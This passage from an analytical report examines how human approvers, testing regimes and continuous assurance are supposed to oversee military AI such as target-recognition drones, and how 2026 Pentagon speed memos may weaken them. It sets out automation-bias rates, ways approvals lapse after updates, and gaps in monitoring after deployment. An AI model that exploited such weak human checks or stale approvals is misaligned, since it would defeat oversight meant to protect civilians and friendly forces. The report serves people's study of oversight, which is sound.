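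A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement over force (Gallego, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The provision will have no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

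According to NDTV, the April 2026 targeting doctrine envisages AI acting under human monitoring, but also says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting and don't authorise any weapon. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but even if that is true today, it may not be in five years.

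### When a human approver adds safety

A human approver is a part of the system that can fail, and psychologists have measured how often people fail in other settings. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Students with a usually reliable computer aid missed about 41% of the events it didn't flag, while students without an aid missed about 3%. Students also followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed the right answer.

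Soldiers are better trained than students, and experts seem to resist wrong advice better. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice made them abandon a correct answer. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the errors worse. In a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with AI help. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and those who knew more did so less.

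People can have very little time to check a system's output in a real war. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that intelligence staff spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists.

Suppose the patrol drone sends 1,000 authorisation requests, of which 20 are for the wrong target. If the officer approves wrong requests as often as Skitka's students followed wrong advice, 13 wrong strikes go ahead, instead of the 20 that would without her. But if the developer relaxes its tests because "a human decides", and wrong requests double to 40, then 26 wrong strikes go ahead, which is more than if the drone had kept its original tests and had no officer. The Airbus team's choice of the lowest assurance level for its target-recognition example carries this risk.

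The officer helps most when she has information that didn't come from the drone and enough time to use it, and when no answer from her means no strike. A force could also measure how well she does by mixing 60 false requests into realistic exercises, at the pace and with the jamming she would face in war. If she refuses all 60, the 3/*p* rule supports a miss rate below 5%. If she approves 30, the assurance case shouldn't rely much on her review.

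### Keeping an approval valid after an update

An update usually invalidates only some of the evidence. The table shows what the owner would have to redo for the satellite and the drone.

| Change | Evidence to redo | Evidence that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained camera network | Accuracy tests and any proof about the network | Braking proof and kernel proof |
| New processor | Timing, radiation and accuracy tests on the installed version | Hazard analysis |
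| New monitor code | Proof of the code and timing measurements | Image tests |
| New language model for planning | Tests of its plans and of how well the officer catches its errors | Proof that the planner cannot release the weapon |
| New enemy decoy, with no change to the drone | Recognition tests and the simulator's validation | Proof of the authorisation check |

The last row is easy to miss because the drone itself has not changed. The U.S. Department of Defense requires even unmodified weapons to be monitored for changes in their environment that call for more tests. It also requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

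Smaller software changes need tests to show that critical safety features still work. A new operating state needs its own tests. A change to how the system moves between states, such as letting a drone go straight from "searching" to "armed", may require retesting the whole system.

These rules leave room for argument over what counts as substantial. An approval written as "recognises military vehicles in Europe" would stay valid through many more updates than one that named the network's version. Agreeing on the limits in advance would be better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through plans in which a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. A defence ministry could approve weekly retraining of the drone's recognition network in the same way, provided the authorisation check stays the same and every version passes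 a fixed set of tests.

Continuous assurance automatically tracks which evidence is still valid. Each piece of evidence in the case carries the hash of the software or model it describes. When that hash changes, every claim that relied on the old evidence is marked unsupported until someone repeats the work. The Pentagon's 2026 software instruction moves in this direction. It requires a record of AI models, their versions and important data sets, which must go into an evidence package, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* adds that the instruction connects operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that build and deliver software.

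Hashes can't detect a change in the world, so the owner also has to check the assumptions against measurements in service. Suppose tests suggested that the satellite's camera and laser would disagree by more than 5 metres on one approach in 1,000, but they do so on five of the first 1,000 approaches. If the tested rate still held, the chance of five or more such disagreements would be about 0.4%, assuming the approaches are independent. The owner should stop and find out what has changed, even if no approach came close to a collision.

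### Speed against depth

Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". His memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September, puts this into practice. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Approvers can grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and legal reviews should take no more than ten days once lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. According to the department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo doesn't authorise compromises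 to safety. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy.

Delay should, in principle, count as a risk. Suppose drone attacks kill two people a month at a base, and a new weapon would stop them but needs three more months of testing. Six people would die during the wait. If the weapon has a 5% chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter with ten people on board in that time, fielding it early would cause half a death on average. Fielding it early is the better choice unless that chance exceeds 60%, but the skipped tests are the ones that would show whether it is 5% or 70%. For the inspection satellite, a three-month delay may cost only money, so there is little reason to hurry.

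The memo also appears to guard more against wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, while approving one doesn't appear to require this. That would give officials with many requests an incentive to approve them, since approval takes less work.

Supporters of fast deployment can fairly add that laboratory evidence goes out of date quickly in war, and that field use produces data nothing else can. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, plan to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This should expose systems that fail often, but it is a poor way to find a failure that happens once in 10,000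 missions. Some failures may also go unnoticed, because commanders may not learn that a destroyed vehicle was civilian.

The Army has told its testers to accept suppliers' data when feasible and to "enable, not impede, rapid delivery" of software, according to MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery*. Reusing good data saves time, but the supplier has the strongest reason to leave out a bad result. A tester could repeat a random tenth of the supplier's trials and reject the whole set if the results don't match.

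Quick assessment and thorough assessment conflict less if a force uses them on different parts of the system. The drone's authorisation check rarely changes, so a slow, thorough proof of it will stay valid for a long time. The recognition network may need weekly updates, with quick tests and an interim approval for a small area.

Such approvals work only if someone monitors the fielded system and can withdraw them. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible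 AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.
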